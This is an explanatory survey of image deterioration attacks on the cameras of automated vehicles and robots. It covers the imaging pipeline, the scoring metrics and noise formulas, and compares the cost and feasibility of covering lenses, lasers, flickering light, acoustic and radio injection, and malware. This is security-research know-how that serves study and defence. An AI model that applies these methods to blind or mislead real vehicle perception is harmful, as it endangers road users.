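# Image deterioration attacks on camera sensors: noise, inserted artifacts and blanked regions

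## What an image deterioration attack is, and how a picture reaches the model

An image deterioration attack deliberately lowers the quality of the pictures that a computer vision system receives, to make the system's output wrong. The attacker may add random noise to a picture, draw lines across it or blank out part of it. Automated cars are the usual example because they rely on cameras to find lanes, traffic signs and pedestrians, but warehouse robots and surveillance systems that act on camera images have the same weakness. All of these systems interpret pictures with a perception model, a trained neural network that turns each picture into labels, boxes around objects, a map of the road or, in some designs, driving commands.

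The term "image deterioration attack" comes from *Towards Artificial-Intelligence-Based Cybersecurity for Robustifying Automated Driving Systems Against Camera Sensor Attacks* (Kyrkou, Papachristodoulou and colleagues, 2020), written for CARAMEL, a European project on vehicle cybersecurity. The paper defines it as an attack that degrades the picture until the perception model's output is wrong, without aiming for a particular wrong output. The attacker doesn't care whether the model mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post or for empty road, and doesn't need to know anything about the model. *DriveGuard* (Kyrkou, Papachristodoulou and Theocharides, 2021) kept this definition nearly word for word and described the aim as "a general drop in the image quality". *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, 2015) had already described attacks that try to lower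 the quality of sensor data to disrupt an automated vehicle.

Both CARAMEL papers contrast image deterioration attacks with adversarial examples, which are inputs carrying a perturbation that an attacker has searched for or computed to make a particular model err. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) adds that such an input stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose.

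Papers use these terms differently. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists Gaussian noise, a random value from a normal distribution added to every pixel, among its adversarial techniques, alongside methods that compute the perturbation from the model. Under the 2020 definition, Gaussian noise is only deterioration, because the attacker would add the same noise regardless of which model received the picture.

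The 2020 paper says these attacks require no knowledge of or access to "any model or infrastructure", but in its scenario the attacker installs malicious software in the vehicle's critical systems, which is access to infrastructure. *DriveGuard* narrowed the claim to the perception model. Both papers also call the attacks "more common" than adversarial examples, but they base this on the attacks' simplicity, and neither counts incidents.

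An image deterioration attack can be aimed at part of a scene even though no target label guides it. *DriveGuard* describes lines and blanked regions as more targeted than noise because an attacker can place them over something important, such as a lane marking. This requires knowledge of the scene but not of the model.

Much of the same damage also happens by accident. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) catalogues vehicle camera failures, from dead pixels and banding to ice and dirt on the lens. A perception model receives only pixel values, so mud and paint that look the same in the picture have the same effect on it. Tests on faulty cameras are therefore also evidence about the effects of attacks, though not about their likelihood.

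### From light to a finished image

When a car approaches a cyclist in a red jacket, the picture changes form several times before the software can report a cyclist. The stage at which damage enters largely determines how it looks at the end. Ceccarelli and Secci describe the data at each stage as light, raw data or image. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 77 papers on the security and robustness of vehicle cameras, also includes the scene in front of the lens and the applications that use the camera's output.

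The lens takes in light and passes it on to the later stages. If something covers part of the lens, the picture can be missing part of the scene even when those stages all work perfectly.

A grid of photodiodes, tiny light detectors that measure brightness but not colour, sits behind the lens. A mosaic of colour filters covers the grid so that each photodiode receives light of a single colour. The most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, repeats a two-by-two cell of one red, one blue and two green filters. Kühr and colleagues note that car cameras often use variants in which clear elements replace some of the coloured ones.

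The image sensor then turns light into numbers. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for CMOS sensors, the most widely used kind. During exposure, each photodiode accumulates an electrical charge in proportion to the light that falls on it. During readout, a converter turns the charge into a digital value. A sensor with a rolling shutter does this row by row, reading out one row while the next is still collecting light. Some photodiodes sit under an opaque cover that blocks all light. These optically black pixels should have a value of zero, but heat and other noise in the circuit give them a small value, which later serves as the baseline for black.

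The sensor outputs a raw image with one number per pixel. On the red jacket, a cell might hold 180 behind the red filter, 40 behind each green one and 35 behind the blue. Only the 180's position in the mosaic identifies it as a red value. One row of a Bayer image runs green, red, green, red and the next runs blue, green, blue, green, so a receiver that is off by one row assigns the wrong colours.

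The raw image travels over a cable or a circuit-board trace to the processing unit, usually under a standard called MIPI CSI-2. In the format *EMPalm* (2025) describes, each row consists of a short packet that marks the start of the line, a long packet with a header and the pixel values, and another short packet at the end, with pauses between rows and between frames. A picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels crosses the link as 1,080 such rows, or about two million pixel values. The data travels as a changing voltage on a metal conductor, which also acts as an antenna and so picks up radio interference. Checksums usually reveal the resulting bit errors. According to *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024), many off-the-shelf products then discard the whole faulty row and let later rows fill its place.

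An image signal processor, a chip or program that prepares pictures, then subtracts the black baseline and performs demosaicing, which means estimating each pixel's two missing colours from its neighbours. A finished cell of four pixels contains twelve colour values, of which the sensor measured four and the processor estimated eight. One false raw value can therefore affect the pixels around it. The processor may also reduce noise, correct colour and tone, resize the picture and compress it. The result is an ordinary RGB image, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, commonly on a scale from 0 to 255.

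Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, condense the second half of this journey into one expression:

o = C(R(I))

Here I is the raw image, R the reconstruction, C the vision algorithm and o the output. The radio attacker corrupts only I and cannot alter R or C. Malicious software could instead alter the finished image R(I). The noise tests in *DriveGuard* correspond to that case because they add noise to finished pictures from a street dataset and a driving simulator, after the point where a camera's own noise reduction would have acted. Results for attacks on I may not apply to attacks on R(I), or the reverse.

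Software commonly uses the finished picture to set exposure and gain, so damage to one frame can also change how the camera takes the next.

### What the model returns, and how to score it

Most of the research covers two tasks, object detection and semantic segmentation. In object detection, the model returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "cyclist" and a confidence score. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class to every pixel, producing a labeled map of the scene. Drivable-area segmentation is a special case that marks where the vehicle can safely go. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests it alongside detection because path planning depends on it.

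The simplest score for segmentation is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right label. It has an obvious defect, which a stricter score, intersection over union (IoU), avoids:

IoU = area where prediction and truth overlap / area that either of them covers

For example, a cyclist occupies 100 pixels in a picture of 10,000. The model labels 80 pixels as cyclist, 60 of them correctly, so it misses 40 cyclist pixels and mislabels 20 others. The overlap is 60 and the combined area is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120, so the IoU for the cyclist is 0.5. Pixel accuracy is 99.4 percent, because only those 60 labels are wrong. If the model instead labels all 100 cyclist pixels as road and the rest correctly, the IoU drops to zero, but pixel accuracy only falls to 99.0 percent. Researchers usually report mean IoU, the average over all classes. Kyrkou and colleagues used pixel accuracy for their 2020 noise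 experiment and IoU for adversarial examples, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly.

Detection needs a rule for what counts as a hit. A predicted box normally counts if its class is right and its IoU with a true box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, with each true object matched at most once. Precision is then the share of predicted boxes that are hits, and recall the share of true objects found. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as one works down the list from the most confident box:

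AP = ∫ P(r) dr, for recall r from 0 to 1

In a scene with two cyclists, a detector might predict three boxes, of which the first and third are hits and the second is a false alarm. Precision is 1 when it finds the first cyclist and 2/3 when it finds the second, so the AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. mAP is the mean AP over classes, so if the same detector has an AP of 0.50 for cars, its mAP over the two classes is about 0.67. mAP50 uses a threshold of 0.5, and mAP50:95 is an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

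PSNR and SSIM, by contrast, involve no perception model at all. They compare a damaged picture with the clean one. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average over all pixels of the squared difference between the two pictures:

PSNR = 10 × log10(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the highest possible pixel value, usually 255. A higher PSNR means less error. If every pixel is off by 10, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 10 × log10(65,025 / 100), about 28 decibels.

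SSIM, the structural similarity index, works on small windows of the picture and compares their brightness, contrast and pattern. For a clean window with mean μ and variance σ², and a damaged one with mean μ′ and variance σ′², it is

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c1) / (μ² + μ′² + c1)] × [(2s + c2) / (σ² + σ′² + c2)]

where s is the covariance of the two windows and c1 and c2 are small constants, by default about 6.5 and 58.5 for values up to 255. The score for the picture is the average over windows, and 1 means identical. Consider a window with mean 100 and variance 400. Brightening every pixel by 20 gives an MSE of 400 and an SSIM of 0.98. Painting the window a flat grey of 100 also gives an MSE of 400, hence the same PSNR of 22 decibels, but the SSIM falls to 0.13 because the pattern has gone.

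### Why a good picture can still mean a bad result

PSNR averages error over the whole frame, so it can stay high even when a small but important object is erased. In a picture of a million pixels, a distant pedestrian might cover 1,000. If those pixels are painted over in the colour of the road, changing each by 50, the MSE of the whole picture is only 2.5. The PSNR is then 44 decibels, far above the 28 of the picture that was slightly off everywhere, even though the pedestrian has been removed. SSIM gives the painted windows low scores, but it averages them with thousands of intact ones, so the overall score barely drops.

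Large tests confirm that the usual image quality scores are poor predictors of how well vision models perform. In *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025) ran 75 vision models on 2.5 million damaged images and compared these scores with a combined measure of whether the models' outputs stayed stable and correct. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, was 0.24 for PSNR and 0.30 for SSIM in image classification, and 0.32 and 0.44 in object detection. *Embodied Multimedia* (2026), a tutorial on vision for robots, reports a similarly poor correlation from a database of more than 2.25 million samples. Wang, Zhang and Lin also varied the damage to the main object and the background separately, and found that performance fell quickly as damage to the object increased but only gradually as damage to the background increased.

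*ML-CLIPSim* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2026) paired damaged versions of the same picture whose PSNR matched to within about half a decibel, and recorded which version changed the outputs of several pretrained models less. PSNR had a rank correlation of just 0.03 with these results, but the matching all but guarantees that figure, so it should not be held against PSNR in general. The more telling result is that the paper's own measure, which compares pictures through the internal features of a neural network, correctly predicted which version changed the outputs less in 83 percent of pairs. Pictures with nearly equal PSNR can therefore still differ predictably in how they affect a model's performance.

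*Data Quality Matters* (Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues, 2025) found stronger correlations in 2,126 street images from the KITTI driving dataset, with 0.58 between PSNR and mAP and 0.62 between SSIM and mAP. For small objects, the figures fell to 0.43 and 0.46. The changes came from compression and from computer-rendered copies of the scenes. Both affect the whole frame, which probably explains much of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results. A frame-wide average is a fair guide to what happened to the cyclist when damage is spread evenly, but a poor one when the damage is a blanked patch or a single line.

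The same mismatch appears when the aim is to repair pictures. *DriveGuard* compared two repair networks that differed only in their training objective. The one trained to maximise SSIM restored images with a slightly lower PSNR than the one trained to minimise squared error, 28.2 against 28.6 decibels. Yet the segmentation model labelled 61 percent of pixels correctly on images from the SSIM-trained network, against 57 percent on images from the other.

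## Where an attacker can damage the picture, and what it costs

An attacker who knows nothing about the perception model still needs access to the picture somewhere between the scene and the model. Smearing mud on a lens only requires getting within arm's reach, but editing frames with malicious software requires breaking into the vehicle's computers first. Kyrkou and colleagues called image deterioration attacks "rather simple", and they had good grounds for saying so about the knowledge of the model these attacks require, but not about the access.

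Many attacks also require knowledge of the camera. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that use light, sound and radio waves against sensors of all kinds, from microphones to touchscreens. It rates each attack by its range, the price and size of the equipment, and how much the attacker must know about the sensor, rather than the system behind it. These ratings are only a rough guide to the cost of attacking a camera, since most of the attacks surveyed target other sensors.

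### At the lens

Covering or soiling the lens is the cheapest method. Anyone who can touch the camera, or hit it with something thrown, can put mud, paint or tape on it with no skill and almost no expense. The result is a blanked region, or a blurred one if the layer is thin, and it stays in every frame without further effort until someone cleans the lens. This persistence is useful for hiding an object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, point out that such an attack has to succeed in frame after frame, because tracking software can keep following an object despite an occasional missed detection.

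The main drawback for the attacker is the risk of getting caught, since they have to approach a machine that is filming. When someone slashed the tyres of several Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco, the cars' cameras recorded most of the attacks, KQED reported, and the police soon linked the attacks to one person and one rental car.

An attacker can also damage the picture from a distance by shining a bright light at the camera. A photodiode can hold only a limited charge, and once it reaches that limit, more light doesn't increase its output. A strong beam therefore turns part of the picture white and erases the scene behind it. The camera may respond by shortening its exposure, which darkens the rest. Because all optical sensors saturate, the attacker needs no details of the particular camera. Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues blinded a commercial driver-assistance camera with light in 2015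 experiments. Xiao and colleagues found laser attacks on optical sensors that worked from more than 10 metres away, some of them with handheld devices costing less than $100.

Aiming is hard despite the low price of the equipment. The attacker must keep a narrow beam on a small lens, perhaps on a moving car, and Xiao and colleagues note that this often requires a fixed mount. Zhang, Luo and colleagues report the same problem and add that light distorts nearby objects less effectively than distant ones, because a nearby object fills more of the picture. This limits the attack, since nearby objects are the ones that make a car brake or swerve.

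A flickering light can damage parts of an image without whiting it out. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) exploits the row-by-row readout of rolling-shutter cameras. A light that switches on and off faster than the camera takes pictures falls on some rows and misses others, leaving bands across the image. The researchers demonstrated this on seven cameras, from cheap internet-connected models to semi-professional surveillance cameras. With the most effective settings, they hid up to 75 percent of the objects that modern detectors would otherwise have found. An attacker can predict the size of the bands from the camera's datasheet alone, but needs to see the detector's output to know which bands hide the most objects.

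Sound can also spoil a picture if the camera has an image stabiliser. A stabiliser measures the camera's movement with a tiny vibrating gyroscope and shifts the lens or the image to cancel it. Sound close to the gyroscope's natural frequency makes it register movement that isn't there, and the stabiliser blurs a steady picture by compensating for that false movement. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used this effect to make four academic object detectors and a commercial one from Baidu's Apollo driving system miss objects, misclassify them or detect objects that weren't there. The physical tests used a smartphone camera.

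*Poltergeist* is a borderline case of image deterioration, because the researchers searched for blur patterns that would make the detectors err. Blurring the picture without such a search would be plain deterioration. Either way, the attacker needs to know the gyroscope's natural frequency, and a camera without a motion-sensing stabiliser is immune to this attack. Xiao and colleagues found a maximum range of 7.7 metres for sound attacks on sensors other than microphones, and such attacks typically need an amplifier that is awkward to carry.

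### Between the sensor and the model

Radio interference reaches the image data after the sensor has captured it, so the attacker needs neither contact with the camera nor a line of sight to the lens. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (Köhler, Baker and Martinovic, 2022) showed that radio waves can change the brightness of individual pixels in a CCD, or charge-coupled device, an older type of sensor still common in professional and scientific cameras. The attack disrupted an automatic barcode scanner. For CMOS sensors, researchers have concentrated on the digital link to the processor, where interference can cause lost rows that show up as colour strips in the image.

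Radio attacks are probably the least practical of the physical methods. The attacker has to know which frequencies the wiring picks up, usually by testing an identical device first. Of the radio attacks that Xiao and colleagues reviewed, many worked only within 10 centimetres, and several needed equipment worth more than $10,000. Xiao and colleagues expect the cost to fall, because researchers often use laboratory instruments that can do far more than the attack requires. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also consider sound and radio attacks to have limited feasibility in the real world, because both need close range and precise alignment, and shielding or background noise can defeat them.

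Malicious software gives the attacker the most control. A program between the camera and the perception model can change any pixel in any frame, so it can produce every kind of deterioration exactly where the attacker wants it. This needs no special hardware, but it takes the most skill, because the attacker has to break into the vehicle's systems and then reach the part that handles images. For their noise experiment, Kyrkou and colleagues assume the attacker already has this access.

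The cost of a break-in also grows differently with the number of cars than the cost of the other methods. An attacker who smears mud on lenses has to visit every car. A software flaw may be expensive to find, but if a whole fleet runs the same software, attacking the second car could cost very little. Breaking in therefore suits a well-funded attacker with many targets, and makes little sense for someone who wants to disrupt one vehicle.

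### Why add noise instead of doing something worse?

An attacker who controls the software in a car's critical systems may be able to shut off the camera, replay an old picture, falsify the list of detected objects or interfere with the steering, so they seem to have little reason to add noise to the picture instead.

Kyrkou and colleagues remark that some adversarial examples are hard to reproduce outside the computer, because an attacker can't easily rearrange a street to change one chosen pixel. Malicious software avoids this difficulty by writing pixel values directly. It might even let the intruder copy the perception model and compute a perturbation from it. An intruder who can add noise this way can therefore also use adversarial examples more easily, so noise loses an advantage over them.

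One reply is that noise looks like a fault, since a grainy or striped picture resembles several of the camera failures that Ceccarelli and Secci catalogued. A workshop might replace the camera and never look for an intruder. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) accept that deniability, or a longer time before discovery, can benefit an attacker, though they found no convincing case in which the attack had to be undetectable. Deniability is also a better argument for using mud than malware, because mud on a lens is ordinary, while malware may leave files and log entries that no hardware fault would produce.

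Adding noise also spares the attacker a lot of reverse engineering. Picture formats follow published standards, but the messages that control a particular car's steering may not, and the attacker would then have to work out what they mean. An intruder who has compromised the camera's software also doesn't necessarily control the steering computer, so spoiling the picture could be the most harmful attack available to them.

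The third reply is that noise is portable. It doesn't depend on any particular network, while an adversarial example computed for one network may fail on the next version. Kyrkou and colleagues saw accuracy fall in all three segmentation models they tried. But portability alone can't explain why an attacker would choose noise, because switching the camera off is at least as portable. A car can easily detect that it has no picture and stop, whereas a bad picture may leave it driving on false information. This fits the aim Kyrkou and colleagues assumed, which was to make the system behave wrongly without failing completely.

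Even so, replaying an old but clean picture would also be portable, and no loss of quality would give it away. Adding noise makes most sense for an intruder who has limited access and wants the damage to pass for a fault. An intruder with full control of the vehicle usually has better options.

### The cheapest method that works

Why an attacker would add noise is part of a wider question about which attacks are worth the effort. Gilmer and colleagues considered a popular case from research on adversarial examples, a stop sign subtly changed so that a self-driving car misreads it. Making such a sign takes expertise, and it may not work on the model in the car. An attacker who wants a crash at that junction could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it over. Hiding or removing the sign works against every model, from every angle and in any light. Signs also go missing without an attacker,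 when the wind blows them down, so designers have to plan for this anyway.

Crude damage to an image takes less effort than computed damage, which favours image deterioration attacks over adversarial examples. The same argument can also count against image deterioration attacks, because an attacker could instead knock over the road sign at a junction without affecting the camera, which would still take an accurate picture. When an attacker has an easier route to the goal that needs no error by the model, Gilmer and colleagues take this as an indication that the research problem may have missed something important about security.

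They give another example, in which spoiling the picture looks like the rational choice. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets could in theory design an adversarial licence plate to fool the software that reads it, but a person may check the photograph and would read the plate correctly. Fake mud, a retractable cover or a spray intended to overexpose the photograph would defeat both the software and the person. The driver alters the plate rather than the camera, but the purpose is the same as in an image deterioration attack.

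A small experiment in the same paper shows how effective crude damage can be. The researchers drew a line at a random angle across each picture given to a digit-recognition model with the best defence then known against small computed perturbations. Half the time, they produced an error within six tries. They used no information about the model's weights, design or training data, but they could see its answers. Someone standing beside a road usually can't see the output of a passing car's detector.

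Ignoring the defender's model also puts the attacker at a disadvantage. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples and train a new model on them. An attacker who computes a new perturbation for each new model is harder to stop.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. An attacker can use a gradient to work out how to change each pixel to increase a model's error. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that they could trace to adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, its detector gave uncertain results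 for about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that had been around for decades.

Researchers rarely measure the money or human effort these attacks take. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a price in dollars, and none counted human effort. Most papers count queries to the model instead. This can mislead, because the number of queries may not reflect the time an attack takes. In a 2021 phishing contest, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first.

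Phishing is an imperfect guide to attacks on cameras. A criminal can put up thousands of pages and lose nothing when most of them fail, but someone who attacks a car in the street may get only one attempt. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, and treats changes made without any knowledge of the model or queries to it as the most practical attacks. Such changes are the closest parallel to random noise in a picture, although network traffic has to follow rules that don't apply to pixels.

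The lack of recorded incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove attackers don't compute gradients, because a successful attack might leave no evidence. The same caution applies to image deterioration attacks, perhaps more strongly, since a good one would look like a broken camera.

### What people do to robotaxis

The many recorded incidents involving robotaxis are the best available evidence of what people with physical access choose to do. In San Francisco in 2023, activists put traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise cars, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo robotaxi vandalism spree filmed by gang on cellphones* (2024), and in September 2024 groups sprayed graffiti on three Waymo cars in one evening. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people smashed, spray-painted and burned a row of parked Waymos, as de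 Guzman and Sutherland (2025) reported in *TIME*.

A few cases involve the sensors. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) alleges that a man placed a cone on the "dome/sensors" of one car and damaged the top sensor of another. In July 2026 a man climbed onto a Waymo in East Hollywood and tore pieces off its lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026). Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reported in December that Denver police believed one man had egged Waymos about 30 times since September 2026. Waymo had to take the cars out of service and put the cleaning bill at up to $2,000 per car. Prosecutors doubted that the man had committed a crime, because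 he had caused no lasting damage.

None of these reports describes someone covering a camera to make a car misread the road, or a car misreading the road because its camera was covered. People mostly wanted to stop the cars, damage them or protest against them, and picture quality hardly matters for those purposes. Stopping a car by putting a cone on its bonnet even depends on a good picture. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard it can't pass, so the car stays where it is.

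People can stop a robotaxi without even a traffic cone. In May 2026 a Waymo with a passenger inside reportedly remained immobilised after a man grabbed its bumper, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*. Pranksters can also disrupt robotaxis without touching them. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (2026) concerns a prank that sent 50 of them to one street. An attacker who only wants a robotaxi to stop therefore has little reason to tamper with its camera images. Causing a collision is harder, because the damage to the images must be bad enough to mislead the car but not so obvious that the car stops.

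### How far the laboratory results carry

Recent surveys give reasons beyond cost to doubt that these attacks are realistic. Robotaxis usually combine cameras with lidar and radar, so the other sensors may still detect an object missing from the picture. Zhang, Luo and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that only four had been tested against a system that combines sensors. They also warn that test systems built by connecting a few AI models can behave differently from a complete driving system.

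Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found too little real-world testing and too much reliance on short trials. They don't conclude that combining sensors solves the problem. In a simulation, they attacked the camera with an infrared laser and the lidar with false signals at the same time, and the combined system accepted the resulting phantom objects, though an attack that has to fool both sensors at once is no longer cheap.

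Xiao and colleagues argue that neural networks can pick out useful information from noisy or partly corrupted data, so an attack that visibly damages the signal may not change the result. They think a successful attack on such a system generally has to be guided by the model's weaknesses. If they are right, an attacker who saves money by ignoring the model gets a less reliable attack. How much less reliable depends on the kind and amount of damage.

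The table compares the five entry points. The last column gives the strongest kind of demonstration in the work and incidents described above.

| Entry point | Access | Equipment and skill | Damage to the picture | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered or soiled lens | Touch or throwing distance | Household materials, no skill | Blanked or blurred region that lasts until cleaning | Incidents with cones and eggs on real robotaxis, but no report of a misread road |
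| Dazzling light | Line of sight, in some tests over 10 metres | From under $100; aiming is difficult, and bands require knowledge of the camera | White areas or bright bands | Tests on commercial cameras |
| Sound against the stabiliser | Within several metres | Loudspeaker and usually an amplifier; knowledge of the gyroscope | Blur | Tests with a smartphone camera |
| Radio interference | Close to the camera or cable, often within centimetres | Often thousands of dollars; specialist skill and tests on an identical device | Altered pixels, lost rows, colour strips | Laboratory tests |
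| Malicious software | Control of the software that handles images | No special hardware, but the skill to break in | Any kind, anywhere in the frame | Tests of the damage on images, without a break-in |

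## Random noise in the pixels

Malicious software can add noise to a picture with a few lines of code. It draws a random number for each colour value and uses it to change that value. Researchers mostly test four kinds of noise.

### Four formulas and one loop

In the formulas below, x is the clean pixel value, from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and y is the noisy value. N(0, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

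Gaussian noise: y = x + n, where n is a random value from N(0, σ²)

Salt-and-pepper noise: y = 0 with probability p/2, y = 1 with probability p/2, and otherwise y = x

Speckle noise: y = x + x × n, where n is a random value from N(0, σ²)

Poisson noise: y = k / λ, where k is a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean λx

Gaussian noise changes nearly every pixel value, and by a similar amount in bright and dark areas. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most values alone and sets the rest to black or white. Speckle noise grows with brightness, so a white van turns grainy while a black tyre stays black. Poisson noise, also called shot noise, imitates light arriving as single photons. For a pixel of brightness x, on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is √(x/λ), where λ is the number of photons a fully bright pixel would collect, so a picture made from few photons is grainy.

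The procedure is the same for all four:

1. Convert the picture's values from the usual 0–255 scale to 0–1.
2. Draw a new random number for every value and apply the formula.
3. Set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.
4. Convert the values back to 0–255, round them and pass the picture on to the perception model.

Step 3, known as clipping, can make strong Gaussian noise start to look like salt-and-pepper noise, because it turns pixels with values outside the range black or white.

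The meaning of "10 percent noise" also differs between papers. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, write the salt-and-pepper formula for each colour value separately, whereas *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) describes replacing whole pixels. If each colour value has a separate 10 percent chance of being replaced, about 27 percent of pixels have at least one wrong value, and coloured specks appear across the picture. Replacing whole pixels at the same rate puts black and white specks on 10 percent of them and gives the same expected squared error.

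### A worked example

Take a picture that is mid-grey everywhere, so that x = 0.5, and replace 10 percent of its pixels with black or white. Each replaced pixel is off by 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. The other 90 percent have no error. The mean squared error is therefore 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and

PSNR = 10 × log10(1 / 0.025) ≈ 16 dB

The error is smallest for a mid-grey picture. In an all-black picture, half of the replaced pixels stay black and the other half are off by the full range, which doubles the mean squared error to 0.05 and lowers the PSNR to 13 dB. Real pictures fall between these two cases.

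Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 on the 0–255 scale, a common setting in research on noise removal, has a mean squared error of 25² = 625 and a PSNR of 10 × log10(65,025 / 625), or about 20 dB. The salt-and-pepper noise has 2.6 times the squared error even though it changes only one pixel in ten. Gaussian noise would match it at a standard deviation of about 40.

### The early experiments

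In 2020, Kyrkou and colleagues measured how noise affects segmentation. They collected pictures from cameras on a virtual car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran three segmentation models on them. The models differed in their backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the picture. The backbones were ResNet50, the deeper ResNet101 and the much lighter MobileNetV2. The researchers then added noise at increasing strengths and recorded pixel accuracy.

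Noise made all three segmentation models less accurate. The ResNet101 model was the most accurate, but it lost almost half its accuracy at the highest noise level, and the researchers considered the result unusable for an autonomous vehicle. A loss of that size in pixel accuracy means the model mislabelled large areas, not just a few distant pedestrians. In the printed example, cyclists also vanished from the segmentation map. The text doesn't give a value for the highest noise level, so the experiment shows that noise can ruin segmentation but not how much noise it takes.

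In April 2017, Hosseini and colleagues uploaded pictures to the demonstration website of Google's Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels images, finds faces and reads text. They added salt-and-pepper noise in steps of 5 percentage points until none of the labels matched the originals. The service labelled a teapot "Biology" at 10 percent noise and an aeroplane "Bird" at 20 percent. Across 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, all the original labels were gone at an average of 14.25 percent noise, and 35 percent was enough for every picture. Face detection tolerated more noise, failing at an average of 23.8 percent in 40 portraits. Gaussian noise gave similar results.

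The researchers called their noisy images adversarial examples, but under the 2020 definition random noise counts only as deterioration. An attacker who can't see the answers could skip the gradual increase in noise and start at 35 percent.

In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) extended the test to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They used 100 pictures of cats, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and counted an attack as successful when the service's top label was no longer "cat". Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time on Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, and about 50 percent of the time on Amazon. They guessed that Amazon cleaned up pictures before analysing them.

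These success rates overstate the effect of the noise. Microsoft's service recognised only 58 of the 100 cats in the clean pictures, so it would have scored as fooled 42 percent of the time without any noise. The other three recognised 97 to 99. The rule also favoured the attacker, since a service that answered "mammal" would have counted as fooled. This may help explain why 1 to 4 percent salt-and-pepper noise was enough in 2019, although Google's service had withstood more than three times as much on average in 2017.

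All of these models are now several generations old. The experiments showed that random noise alone could defeat a commercial product, but they are a poor guide to what current models can withstand.

### When the noise has no units

The strength of the noise is worth checking before comparing newer results, because the published settings can be badly misleading. In *DriveGuard*, Kyrkou and colleagues tested their repair networks at noise variances of 1, 4, 9 and 16 but didn't state the scale. On the 0–255 scale, a variance of 16 means a standard deviation of 4 and a PSNR of about 36 dB, which is nearly invisible. On the 0–1 scale, the standard deviation would be four times the distance from black to white. Clipping would then turn about 90 percent of the values in a mid-grey picture fully black or white, and the PSNR would be about 6 dB. Even a variance of 1 would do this to 62 percent of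 the values.

The paper contains conflicting evidence about the scale of the noise variance. The researchers generated the noise with scikit-image, a Python library whose noise function expects a variance on the 0–1 scale. But the results are hard to reconcile with variances on that scale. After a simple median filter, the mean squared error averaged about 0.002 on the 0–1 scale across all levels. No median filter could reach an error that low if more than a percent or two of the pictures had lost almost all their content. The Gaussian noise was therefore probably close to invisible, and much of the damage in those tests must have come from other sources, such as the inserted artifacts and the salt-and-pepper noise, which replaced 10 to 40 percent of the values.

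Goodman and Wei's noise levels are also ambiguous. Their mildest Gaussian setting is "var = 0.05", but their formula squares var, as if it were a standard deviation. If 0.05 is the standard deviation, the PSNR is 26 dB and the picture is slightly grainy. If it is the variance, as scikit-image would treat it, the PSNR is 13 dB and the picture is very noisy.

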